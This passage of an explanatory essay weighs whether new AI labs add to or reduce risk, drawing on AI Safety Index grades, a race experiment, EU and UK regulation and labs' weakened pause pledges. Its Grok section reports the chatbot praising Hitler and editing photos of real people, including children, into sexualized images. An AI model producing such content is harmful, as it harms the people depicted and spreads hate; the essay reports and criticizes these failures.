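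The most important later change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do. The index doesn't attribute any of these changes to a new lab, and the three leaders are so close together that they are more obvious rivals to each other than a new lab is.

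New labs may matter more to a future agreement to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for labs to slow down together, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. But the labs' offers to pause apply only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify. Each new lab near the frontier is another company that has to agree. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, is voluntary. It covers safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

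### How careful the entrants are

A lab that is behind has a reason to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this on pairs of volunteers, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money, but also a growing risk that reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The volunteers' choices depended on what their opponent did and on fear of falling behind, not only on their taste for risk. Labs, unlike the volunteers, have lawyers, customers and regulators, so the result is only suggestive.

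The grades of real companies are at least consistent with it. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. These are the grades for the four established labs and the two entrants it covers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
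| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D- |

Mistral came last of the nine companies. The ranking roughly follows the labs' capabilities. Labs that are behind may be cutting corners to catch up, or they may see less need for precautions when stronger models are already on sale. The second explanation does not apply to Grok 4, which was among the best models available when xAI released it in July 2025 without a system card (the document in which a developer reports its safety tests). xAI published one the following month.

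The index relies mainly on public information, so companies score lower if they disclose little. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered its survey. The index also leaves out SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection.

A safety framework describes the dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. xAI has published one, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking failed tests to release decisions, and no tests of whether Grok could speed up AI research. Mistral had not published a framework, and the reviewers criticized its leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI.

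Mistral signed the EU's entire code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral's signature is compatible with its failing grade because the code lets a company give its framework to regulators without publishing it in full, and the strictest duties apply only to the largest models.

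EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of training compute, Thinking Machines' Inkling is just over that threshold, while Inkling-Small, which performs about as well, is probably far below it. A rule based on compute could therefore miss some of the new labs' models as their methods improve. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

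Among the new labs, the best documented outside safety tests are those Thinking Machines arranged before releasing Inkling 2 Small's weights. Such tests matter more for an open-weight model than a closed one, because the developer cannot take the weights back after release.

### Grok's failures

In July 2025, the day before xAI released Grok 4, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized, deleted posts and blamed outdated instructions that had made the chatbot imitate users' extreme posts. The company had already begun publishing Grok's standing instructions after an incident that May, when the chatbot kept raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

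The worst failure began in late December 2025, when X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from the week after Christmas and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualized images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate based on a sample.

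Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. Musk called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship". Within days X said it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, though only in places where such images are illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

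Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Lack of money cannot explain this, because a hundred more people at $1 million a year each would have cost $100 million, less than 1% of the $12.7 billion that the AI business spent on equipment and buildings that year. The race model does not explain it well either, because a filter on edited photographs would hardly have delayed the next Grok. Vergnolle blames a pursuit of "speed, edginess, and market value". She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok.

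The EU has since banned AI tools that undress people in images, whichever company makes them. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Grok was never the best image generator, and the harm it caused did not depend on xAI beating other labs. The Grok case is the clearest evidence that an additional well-funded lab can add to the danger through its own products.

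### The case for more labs

Anthropic is the best argument that a new lab can improve safety. In September 2023 it published the first detailed policy tying the release of models to safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within eight months. Anthropic now leads in five of the index's six categories. But its best overall grade is a C+, it has weakened its promise to pause, and its success gave OpenAI a strong rival to race against.

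In theory, a cautious entrant can have some influence on its competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and a government project designed for safety could have the same effect. Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab, because the others slow down only partly. A lab also has to be close to the frontier for its restraint to give others room to slow down.

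SSI is the entrant most explicitly devoted to a safer design, and having no products should spare it some of the pressure that Grok's developers faced. But it has not described its design, so there is no evidence yet that the design is safer. The labs whose models people use also can't adopt a safety method that SSI keeps secret.

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat experiments on a version that never changes, neither of which a closed service fully allows. Reflection, Thinking Machines and Mistral have each released large models that researchers can study this way. But anyone can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and services such as Tinker make this cheap. So far the entrants' open models have trailed the frontier, which limits both the danger and what researchers can learn about the most capable systems.

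In Gan's model, openness could even end the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. But the leading labs don't publish their findings, and even Reflection shares only some of its own.

The remaining argument is about concentrated power. If only one or two companies controlled the best AI, they might become too important for governments to regulate. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns of this but adds that a more decentralized market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices. It treats both as risks to national security (CNAS, 2026). New labs that release open-weight models do give customers an alternative that no supplier can withdraw.

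However, more labs do not necessarily spread power among more people. Musk controls SpaceX, Mira Murati controls Thinking Machines, and Nvidia owns part of nearly every large entrant. SpaceX has the most computing power of the entrants, but rents much of that capacity to Anthropic, one of the companies whose power SpaceX might have limited.
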